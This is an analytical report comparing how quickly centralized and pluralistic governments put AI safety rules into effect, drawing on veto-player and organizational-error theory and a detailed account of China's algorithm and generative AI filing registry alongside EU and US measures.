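# Do centralized directives put AI safety measures in place faster than pluralistic systems?

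## What is being compared and how speed is measured

Governments began to write binding safety rules for artificial intelligence in the early 2020s, and some finished far sooner than others. China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, on 11 April 2023. The rules took effect on 15 August, 126 days later, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years later.

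The gap in speed is real, but it does not by itself show that a single centre giving orders is faster than many bodies who must agree, partly because the two texts are very different in size. The Chinese measures have 24 articles and rely on existing statutes, so an official who wants to punish a violation mostly turns to the Cybersecurity Law or the Data Security Law. The AI Act has 113 articles and set up a new body of law, with its own bans, duties and authorities. A short rule based on existing statutes would probably pass faster in the EU too.

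The EU has since moved faster. The Commission published a package of amendments to the Act on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. But much of the package postponed the EU's own rules for high-risk systems. Neither the Chinese nor the European dates show whether any company changed what it was doing.

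This section compares which way of setting rules gets a requirement working sooner, which gets it obeyed more reliably, and which spreads a mistaken rule further before somebody corrects it.

### Two ways of setting a rule

A *centralized directive* is a requirement that one authority sets and that lower offices and firms must carry out and cannot block. In a *pluralistic system*, several independent bodies (legislatures, states, courts, firms) can each block, amend or start a measure. A related concept in the governance literature is polycentricity, which *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) describes as independent governing bodies existing side by side without a single central authority. The definition used here is narrower because it depends on who can stop or change a rule.

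Du coded policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found the familiar contrast between a rights-based EU, a market-driven United States and a state-centric China. These labels describe what the documents emphasize, but they are a poor guide to who can block or delay a rule, because all three governments mix centralized and pluralistic elements.

The Cyberspace Administration of China adopted its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) at an internal meeting on 23 May and published them seven weeks later. The document shows that six other bodies also approved the rules, among them the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. The public had a month to comment, and the final text was less strict than the April draft. The draft, as Huang, Toner and colleagues render it in *Translation* (2023), required generated content to be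 "true and accurate". The final version only requires providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate. After publication, provincial and city governments could not veto the rules, but they could still decide how many staff to assign and how hard to press local companies.

The EU is mixed in the opposite way. Its laws need the agreement of many governments, but one unit of the Commission, the AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models (the Act's term for models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots). US presidents issue executive orders that federal agencies must carry out, but a successor can cancel them just as quickly. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety in January 2025.

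It makes more sense to compare single measures than whole countries, because the same measure can pass through one stage where nobody is allowed to object and another where almost anybody can.

### Four dates

For each measure, four dates matter:

1. **First public draft.** People outside government can read a proposed text.
2. **Entry into legal force.** The text becomes law, or the order becomes binding.
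3. **First known enforcement.** An authority uses the rule on a particular company or office, for example through a formal demand for information, an order or a fine.
4. **First independent measurement of compliance.** Somebody other than the regulator and the regulated companies checks how many of them comply.

Each of these dates can be hard to apply. A presidential order often becomes public only when the president signs it, so its first two dates coincide. Some laws enter into force well before companies have anything to comply with. The first bans in the AI Act began to apply six months after the Act entered into force, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A duty can also apply before anyone has the power to enforce it. According to the European Commission, the makers of the most advanced models had to meet their obligations from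 August 2025, a year before its enforcement powers began. The AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That is a delay of about a year if measured from when the obligations began to apply, but only three weeks if measured from when the enforcement powers began.

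The word "known" in the third date matters most for China. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions and notes that information about Chinese enforcement is more public in some sectors than in others. A late third date for China may mean that officials started late, or only that they publicized their work late.

The fourth date is the hardest to find. Prabhakar and colleagues score only what each government's rules provide on paper, and they state that the score does not estimate enforcement success. That limit is sensible for a study of texts, but it leaves open whether enforcement succeeds, which is what people affected by AI care about most. It helps to separate *formal compliance*, where the required paper, filing or label exists, from *effective compliance*, where the behaviour or risk the rule targets has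 changed.

As an invented example, suppose a government publishes a draft rule in March 2030 requiring every chatbot to be on a national register and to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. The rule takes effect in June, and by September all fifty chatbot companies in the country have filed the registration form. The regulator sends its first formal demand to a company in November 2031. In March 2033 a university team tests the fifty chatbots and finds that thirty still explain how to make nerve gas. Measured from the draft to the date the rule took effect, the government needed three months. Formal compliance is 100%, but effective compliance is 40%, and nobody found this out until three years after the draft.

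*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 letter in which three civil society groups told EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about, for example, test results and computing power. The groups are advocating stricter enforcement, but their point about self-declaration holds whether or not one shares that aim, because a regulator that reads only what companies submit will mostly learn about formal compliance.

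### What counts as a safety measure

In this report, AI safety measures are requirements of five kinds: testing before release, registration with an authority, labelling of AI-generated content, incident reporting, and limits on dangerous uses. As an example of the last kind, the EU's AI Act now bans nine practices, including social scoring and AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Subsidies, data centre permits and export controls on chips do not count, even where a government defends them on safety grounds.

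Governments mean different things by safety, though, and the difference is sharpest in China. Article 4 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image, and also content that promotes ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. A separate clause requires steps against discrimination. Regulators anywhere might want some of these rules, but the others are political control of speech.

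Political aims also shape who has to register. Services must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC if they have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning they could sway the public. A model that could help someone build a weapon does not meet this test if the public cannot use it. A large number of filings therefore shows that the state has information about services that reach many people, but it shows little about weapons or systems that escape their operators' control.

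The European rules for the most advanced models focus more on those dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, loss of human control over AI, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and damage to fundamental rights. Even this list mixes physical danger with the protection of rights. Comparing a Chinese measure with a European one therefore shows how quickly each government got what it asked for, which may or may not have made anyone safer.

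### Who makes and enforces the rules in December 2026

In China the CAC leads. It has provincial and city offices and shares its staff with the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, so party and state instructions reach companies through the same people. Seven bodies, including the CAC, issued the 2023 rules together, and Article 16 divides supervision among eight kinds of department, including those for education, industry, policing and the press. Inspectors can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms, and officials can order it to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation. The national legislature plays a smaller part. Prabhakar and colleagues note that China had no standalone AI law as of 15 August 2026, although the legislature's standing committee had added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law that apply from January 2026. In their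 view, this arrangement lets the state add a targeted rule quickly but makes the limits of the whole regime harder to see, because the duties are scattered across many texts.

In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and both the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, must agree to them. Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The unit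 that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. As of 17 June, only 9 member states had named both of the authorities they needed, 12 were partway there and 6 had named none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that tracks the law. By late November the Commission was nonetheless pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents.

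The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Congress could pass one, but a bill can stall at many points. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable models), none of which had become law. States supply many of the binding rules for specific uses. Federal agencies apply powers from older laws, and the standards agency NIST maintains a voluntary risk management framework for companies.

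That leaves the president considerable discretion. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement was voluntary, and officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). On 29 September he signed another order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). The same day, the administration presented an accord with industry, and Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump then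 announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It coordinates federal AI policy and dealings with industry (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*).

On paper these were mostly requests, but in practice they may now work more like orders. Hashim and colleagues report that the Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. They also remark that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That remark is an aside in a newsletter and isn't enough to establish that the White House can now stop a launch. But if companies do treat the White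 House's requests as orders, the United States has something close to a centralized directive without a statute, and such a measure may never have the second of the four dates.

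## Why a chain of command can be faster and can spread mistakes

People who expect a central authority to act faster usually begin by counting the bodies that can block a change. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines veto players as the people or bodies that must agree before the law can change. For US federal laws, these are the House, the Senate and the president. In the EU, they are the Council, the European Parliament and, most of the time, the Commission.

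Vetoes narrow the range of rules that can pass, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has no AI rules, and proposals range in strictness from 0 (no rule) to 10. Each veto player has a favourite point on this scale and prefers proposals closer to it. A president who favours 4 would accept anything between 0 and 8, and if she decides alone, she picks 4. A parliament that favours 1 would accept nothing above 2, so the two can agree only on a weak rule. If there is also a second chamber that favours 0, no rule passes.

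The distance between veto players' preferences matters as well as their number. Adding a chamber that favours 3 to the president and the first parliament changes nothing, because the new chamber would accept anything the other two could agree on. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". The seven Chinese bodies behind the 2023 rules on generative AI amount to roughly one veto player if the Communist Party leadership keeps their aims in line, but to more if the ministries disagree in private. Outsiders can't easily tell which is the case.

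The theory concerns how far a law can move more than how long the move takes. The best evidence on speed in Tsebelis's work comes from the EU's history. Until 1987, its governments in practice decided unanimously, so each had a veto. The Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. But the same treaty also set a deadline at the end of 1992, so the voting rule may not fully explain the speed.

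A centre can also impose one standard without waiting for local bodies to work one out. Veetil (2017), in *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, simulated this with numbered agents standing in random order on a line. In the centralized version, agents report their numbers to a coordinator, who puts them in order in a single step. In the decentralized version, neighbours compare numbers and swap places, over as many as 1,000 steps. The coordinator was faster, but some of that speed comes from the assumption that it can read any number of reports in one step, whereas real ministries have backlogs.

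The Chinese government also has leverage over companies. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) notes that Chinese authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group by February 2023 to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. Apple then removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders, also before the generative AI rules took effect that August. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys from them. Companies that depend on the government in so many ways have good reason to obey quickly. European and American regulators, who face courts and long legislative procedures, rarely have that much power. But Zhang also argues that a government with so much money and ambition in the industry has little commitment to regulating it strictly.

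Many independent bodies can still produce a first rule sooner than a central authority. Suppose ten states each take two years on average to pass a law, with random times that follow an exponential distribution. On average, the first state acts after about ten weeks, the fifth after almost 16 months and the last after nearly six years. A central authority that also takes two years on average covers everybody at once. Which system is faster depends on whether the goal is some protection somewhere or the same protection everywhere.

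### What the centre does not know

Hayek (1945) makes the classic argument against deciding everything centrally in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which is about economic planning. He held that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", which people on the spot have and planners lack. He added that planners can collect statistics, but only by lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

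Hayek's argument applies only partly to AI. His remedy was the price system, but regulators cannot learn from market prices that a chatbot is giving dangerous medical advice. For the most capable models, a few companies hold most of the knowledge that regulators lack, and a provincial office may know as little as the central government does. The argument applies better to particular uses of AI. For example, the staff of a rural hospital may notice that a diagnostic tool fails on their patients long before anyone in a ministry does.

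Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued in 1961 that overlapping jurisdictions are not a defect of government and that centralizing the agencies would not fix the problems they cause. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom tested the idea on American police forces in the 1970s and found that small and medium-sized departments generally served similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones. But police patrols are a local service, while chatbot makers sell the same product everywhere, which weakens the case for having fifty regulators check it separately.

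Even when somebody on the spot notices a problem, it has to be reported up the chain. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, stresses that people distort information whenever they pass it on, even when they mean well. Subordinates may also have a motive to hide bad news, since the superior who reads the report often decides on their promotion. Chinese officials, for example, have falsified pollution figures.

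Bad reports do more damage when a central coordinator acts on them. In Veetil's simulation, if agent 3 mistakenly reports the number 5, the coordinator puts it in place 5, and the real agent 5 must stand somewhere else even though its own report was correct. Without a coordinator, two neighbours who make the same kind of mistake only swap places wrongly, and they can swap back later. Veetil concludes that centralization suits urgent problems where the reports are reliable. A fast-moving AI danger would be urgent, but the reports about it might be poor.

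### Who lets bad rules through

Every decision-maker makes two kinds of mistake, rejecting good proposals and accepting bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) showed that the balance between the two depends on how an organization connects its decision-makers. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project must pass one bureau and then the next, while in a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects gets a second chance at another. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz 1988) extended the comparison to any number of members and any required majority.

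Suppose each of three bodies independently approves a good rule with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If all three must agree, a good rule passes 51% of the time (0.8³) and a bad one about 3% of the time (0.3³). If each can act alone, at least one adopts a good rule 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³) and a bad one 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

The last two columns of the table give the average score per proposal when half of all proposals are good. A good rule counts +1, and a bad rule counts −1 in the first of these columns and −3 in the second.

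| Who must approve | Good rule passes | Bad rule passes | Score, bad rule = −1 | Score, bad rule = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One centre | 80% | 30% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| All three bodies | 51% | 3% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Any two of three | 90% | 22% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Any one of three | 99% | 66% | 0.17 | −0.49 |

For the purpose of approval, a Chinese chain of command is a single decider rather than a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because provincial and city offices cannot reject what Beijing decides. EU lawmaking, with its two or three veto players, is much closer to their hierarchy. American states resemble their polyarchy, because any of them can act alone.

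On these numbers, a centre does about as well as three bodies with vetoes when the stakes are equal, and much worse when bad rules are especially harmful. If nine in ten proposals were good, the order would change. With equal stakes, free action by any one body would score 0.83, one centre 0.69 and three bodies with vetoes 0.46. So part of the disagreement about central power is about how good the average proposal is.

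The arithmetic depends on strong assumptions. It requires the bodies to judge independently, but the European Parliament and the Council read the same Commission proposal and hear from many of the same lobbyists. If their judgements coincided perfectly, three vetoes would stop no more bad rules than one. Real legislatures also amend proposals, which can fix a bad one or spoil a good one. Bodies may also change their standards depending on whether others will check their work. When Sah and Stiglitz let bodies choose their own standards, those that could act alone became stricter because nobody would check their work, and those in a sequence became laxer because they could rely on each other. A European Parliament committee that leaves a weak clause for the Council to fix would be an example of the laxer behaviour.

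### How far one mistake reaches

The table counts a bad rule in one state as equal in harm to a bad rule for the whole country, which biases the comparison against the states. Correcting this makes the claim that centralized systems transmit errors precise.

Centralization does not raise the average reach of a mistaken rule if every decision-maker has the same probability *p* of adopting it. If a single centre decides, everybody lives under the rule with probability *p* and nobody does otherwise, so the expected share of people under it is *p*. If *n* regions of equal population decide for themselves, each adopts the rule with probability *p*, so the expected share is again *p*.

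Centralization does change the spread around that average. The variance of the share of people under the mistaken rule is *p*(1 − *p*) for one centre and *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for *n* independent regions. With *p* = 0.3, a centre puts everybody under the rule 30% of the time, while ten independent regions would all adopt it only about six times in a million. But a centre also spares everybody 70% of the time, while at least one of the ten regions adopts the rule more than 97% of the time.

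Regions often copy each other, which makes their decisions correlated. If *r* is the correlation between any two regions, the variance becomes *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. At *r* = 0 this is the formula for independent regions, and at *r* = 1 it is the formula for one centre. For *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10:

| Who decides | Expected share | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre | 30% | 0.210 | 46 points |
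| Ten independent regions | 30% | 0.021 | 14 points |
| Ten regions, *r* = 0.2 | 30% | 0.059 | 24 points |
| Ten regions, *r* = 0.5 | 30% | 0.116 | 34 points |

Even moderate copying removes much of the benefit of having many decision-makers. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, fifty states would spread the risk about as well as two independent ones. Copying does less damage if legislators wait to see how a neighbour's law works, because they can then avoid copying laws that fail.

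Sah made the same point about whole societies by comparing rulers with investment managers. Dividing a fortune among more managers leaves the average return unchanged but makes the total less volatile. He added that volatility matters because a society that falls below some threshold may not recover for a long time, so one disaster can do more harm than several successes do good. If the harm only grows in proportion to the number of people affected, volatility alone is no reason to prefer many regions.

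Some evidence supports Sah's pattern, though it comes from economic growth. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates vary more in more centralized societies, both between countries and within them. The best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. But Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, found that growth varied far more within leaders' terms than between leaders, especially under autocracy, which makes the variation hard to attribute to good and bad rulers.

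The equal averages also depend on the centre and the regions being equally likely to make a mistake. A capital that attracts the best experts might adopt the mistaken rule with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3, which would lower its expected error. Sah doubts the strength of this defence, because candidates learn to pass the selection and the skills a society needs change faster than its exams do. A centre where nobody dares to object might also be more likely than the regions to make a mistake.

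The calculation deals only with rules that harm the people who live under them, which is another gap that matters a great deal for AI. When the mistake is a missing rule, regional borders may not contain the harm. If one state lets a company release a model that helps people build weapons, residents of the other nine are exposed too. Zhang quotes Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman as saying that the lowest common denominator determines AI safety. To the extent that they are right, having ten regulators creates ten chances for AI safety to fail.

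### What gets lost on the way down

So far we have assumed that the centre's orders reach everybody intact. Suppose instead that an order passes through four levels, such as a national ministry, a province, a city and a district, and that officials at each level pass it on faithfully 90% of the time. The order then arrives intact 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If reports on the result pass back up through the same four levels equally reliably, the order and the report both arrive intact only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

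Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of arithmetic famous in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. They counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. Even if each had a 99% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 would be only about half. Many of the people involved could refuse or delay, so the example counts against pluralistic systems at least as much as against chains of command.

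The calculation also underestimates how often orders arrive intact, because officials can try again. If each of the four levels gets a second chance to pass on a lost order, and again succeeds 90% of the time, the order arrives intact 96% of the time. But someone must first notice the loss, which again depends on honest reports.

The length of the chain of command matters more than whether the system is centralized. A national regulator who deals directly with a dozen large companies has a chain of one link, while the European Commission relies on authorities in 27 countries for much of the AI Act. A chain that fails to carry out good orders is just as likely to fail to carry out bad ones. When a district official quietly ignores a foolish instruction, implementation has failed, but the district may be better off.

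### How long a mistake lasts

A mistaken rule that covers a whole country for a month may do less harm than one that covers a tenth of it for five years. Harm is roughly the share of people affected multiplied by the time it takes to discover the mistake and then repeal the rule.

Vetoes slow the repeal of bad rules. Tsebelis observes that institutions which promote stability also make a bad status quo hard to change. If three bodies must agree to repeal a bad rule, and each independently has an 80% chance of recognizing the problem and voting for repeal, all three do so only 51% of the time, compared with 80% for a single centre. Repeal is not quick in the EU even when its institutions agree; they took eight months to postpone some AI Act rules.

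A central government is more likely to be slow to discover a mistake than to correct it. If officials in the capital take 24 months to learn of a mistake and one month to repeal the rule, the mistake lasts 25 months. In a federal country, residents might notice after six months by comparing their state with its neighbours, but if the legislature needs another 18 months to act, the mistake still lasts 24 months.

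Zhang's general account of Chinese regulation fits the slow-discovery pattern. In an interview, Tech Policy Press' *How China Regulates Tech*, she describes it as hierarchical, volatile and fragile. The leadership sets a direction, and agencies follow it even when problems build up. Information reaches the top late, and the leaders then respond with great force. The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, another interview with her, describes the result as repeated cycles of easing and tightening. Between 2020 and 2022 the government punished its technology companies faster than Western regulators could have, and frightened off investors. When the economy slumped in 2023, officials went back to encouraging growth. Zhang thinks such late responses, among which she counts the handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis and the property crackdown, can make a crisis very hard to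 reverse.

A government that can tighten rules quickly can also loosen them quickly. In December 2023, only four months after the licensing rules took effect, lawyers told Zhang that many AI companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices of the CAC instead of obtaining a licence. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan defends this style of government in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), an article in the state-run *China Daily*. She argues that Chinese regulators have kept pace with the technology by responding to particular problems as they appeared instead of waiting for a single overarching law. Narrow rules also limit how far a mistake in any one of them can spread.

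The reply is right that a central government can repeal a policy quickly, but this doesn't show that the government will learn of a mistake in time. China kept its zero-Covid policy for almost three years and then abandoned most of it within weeks. The easing of AI licences is also weak evidence of error correction. Officials changed course quickly because growth had become the priority, and nobody had shown that the stricter procedure was a mistake. Angela Zhang regards the new leniency as dangerous.

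### Predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that could turn out wrong when set against actual measures:

1. Centralized directives should save most of their time between the first public draft and entry into legal force, where vetoes matter. They should have a smaller lead, or none, at first enforcement and at independent measurement. Some American state or city should often act before any national authority does.
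2. Formal compliance should be high under a central order, because filings and labels are easy to demand and count. Effective compliance should fall as the chain grows longer, and be best where the regulator deals directly with a few large companies.
3. Where officials' careers depend on the results they report, independent checks should find worse compliance than the reports do. The gap should shrink when the centre takes its own measurements.
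4. A mistaken central rule should reach nearly everyone at once. A mistaken state law should stay small unless other states copy it or companies apply it nationwide.
5. Centres should discover their mistakes late and repeal them fast, and systems with many vetoes should do the reverse. If a central government leaves a mistake in place for years after its leaders know about it, the main defence of centralized correction fails.

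## China's registry of algorithms and generative AI services

China's filing system for algorithms is a good first test of these predictions because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote the rules, runs the system and publishes the list of services that pass. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

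The registry grew out of three sets of rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" and generative AI. Recommendation algorithms choose what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese term for deepfakes and other synthetic media.

| Rules on | Draft | Final text published | In force | Days from draft to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 4 January 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 186 |
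| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 11 December 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 347 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 126 |

Even without vetoes, the CAC needed almost a year for the deep synthesis rules. It moved fastest on generative AI, where it met the most resistance. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals to soften the April 2023 draft. Baidu, which had just released a limited version of its chatbot Ernie Bot, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final text included many of the suggestions. Since none of the critics could block the rules, the CAC could take the advice it liked without negotiating over the rest.

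The CAC also saved time by reusing an existing procedure. Article 17 of the generative AI rules mostly refers companies to the filing procedure from the recommendation rules, which officials had by then run for more than a year.

### Who has to file

Providers must file if their services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that goes back to a 2018 regulation by the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. That regulation lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos and live streams, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilize people for a particular activity.

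A chatbot fits this description poorly, because it talks to one person at a time. Singer and Sheehan think this may be one reason officials have relaxed a little. A chatbot that makes a mistake about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

The CAC nonetheless applies the phrase to nearly every generative AI product open to the public. The best account of how it does so is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. Bit Wise reports that the duty covers typical chatbots and image generators, including those that developers reach through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). Industry insiders added that officials sometimes include products meant only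 for business customers.

### The ordinary algorithm filing

A company files the details of a recommendation algorithm after launch. Article 24 of the 2022 rules gives the company ten working days from the start of the service to report its name, the form of the service, the field of application and the algorithm type. The company also submits a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public.

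The registry's public text gives little detail. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines the first thirty filings, which the CAC released in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers. The social network Weibo gave an explanation of its "hot search" list that an outsider could have guessed, describing it as the sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate.

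From screenshots in the registry's user manual, Sheehan and Du worked out that companies must tell officials the name and source of every dataset they used to train the algorithm. Companies must also disclose whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal data, and upload a security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials receive the code, and officials might not have understood it. In one meeting, ByteDance employees reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

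The deep synthesis rules used the same procedure but distinguished companies that offer a service from those that supply the technology behind it. Baidu filed Ernie twice, as a service provider for its own app and website and as a technology supplier for its business products. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the ordinary filing is relatively easy and largely a formality.

### The generative AI filing

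On paper, generative AI services follow the same procedure. In practice the CAC has added a second and much harder one, and Chinese lawyers speak of a "dual registration system". From Bit Wise's account, the steps are roughly these:

1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm filing.
2. If the product is open to the public, the generative AI filing begins. Sources disagreed about whether companies apply or wait for the CAC to ask.
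3. The company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. It creates test accounts so that the provincial office of the CAC can question the model before release.
5. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
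6. The provincial office announces the successful filing, and the CAC in Beijing later adds it to a national list.

Step 4 is the least clear. Some lawyers said the CAC has outsourced the testing to other agencies. Some sources said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said these offices only forward documents to Beijing. The CAC has not published the questions testers ask, but all the insiders agreed that controlling content is the top priority. Officials stay in touch with companies after release, and Singer and Sheehan report that specialized CAC teams have audited how models respond to politically sensitive questions.

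Companies do know what they have to test themselves. In February 2024, TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity with close ties to the CAC, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard with much the same tests took its place in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | What they include |
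|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, spreading harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets, unfair competition |
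| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming physical or mental health, reputation, privacy or the right to one's own image |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in areas such as medical information or counselling |

A company needs at least 2,000 test questions that together cover all 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a sample of harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries. People must check at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% of those items must be free of illegal or harmful content.

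Companies that score their own tests can get around such thresholds. Suppose a model answers 88% of the questions acceptably. It has only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on one random sample of 1,000 questions, but a company that draws ten samples and reports the best has about a one in four chance of passing. The test accounts make this less useful, because officials can use them to ask the model their own questions.

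The standard's list of 31 risks does not explicitly mention biological weapons, hacking or loss of control over AI. Officials could treat instructions for making a weapon as illegal content under a catch-all item, but the standard has no separate test for such instructions.

### Registration or licence?

Scholars disagree about whether this system is a registry or a licensing regime. As the previous section described, lawyers told Angela Zhang that many companies merely had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, has argued that regulators ran the process more like a licensing regime, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Officials can use a registry to learn what products exist, but licensing also lets them keep a product off the market, and they could one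 day do so over frontier risks as well.

Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan on new models open to the public, since officials test these models before release and can hold them back. This evidence is limited because it comes from unnamed lawyers whose accounts sometimes contradicted each other, and because Sheehan commented on a draft of the article. Procedures varied so much between companies and from month to month that Zhang's lawyers may have described their own clients' experience correctly.

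The system has since moved partly in Zhang's direction. An app that only calls a model whose filing is complete now only has to be registered with the local CAC office, and 955 apps and features had been registered this way by the end of October 2026. The CAC now runs something close to a licensing system for new public models and a lighter registration system for products built on them.

Nobody outside the government knows how often officials hold a model back, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company can always adjust its model and try again, though some may have to keep doing so for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed a filing. But academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release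 them.

Testing before release is the strictest part of the system and has the weakest basis in the published rules, which still refer to a notice within ten working days of launch. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," as one lawyer told Bit Wise. The four dates are harder to apply to this testing because it had no public draft of its own and no date on which it entered into force. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the generative AI rules took effect. Reviews of new models usually take two to five months, according to Qian in *China’s AI Landscape*, an analysis of the registry's records. If Baidu's review took anywhere near that long, it began before the rules took effect.

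A central regulator can therefore act even faster than its official dates suggest. But this speed leaves companies uncertain, because they cannot look up what the procedure will be next month.

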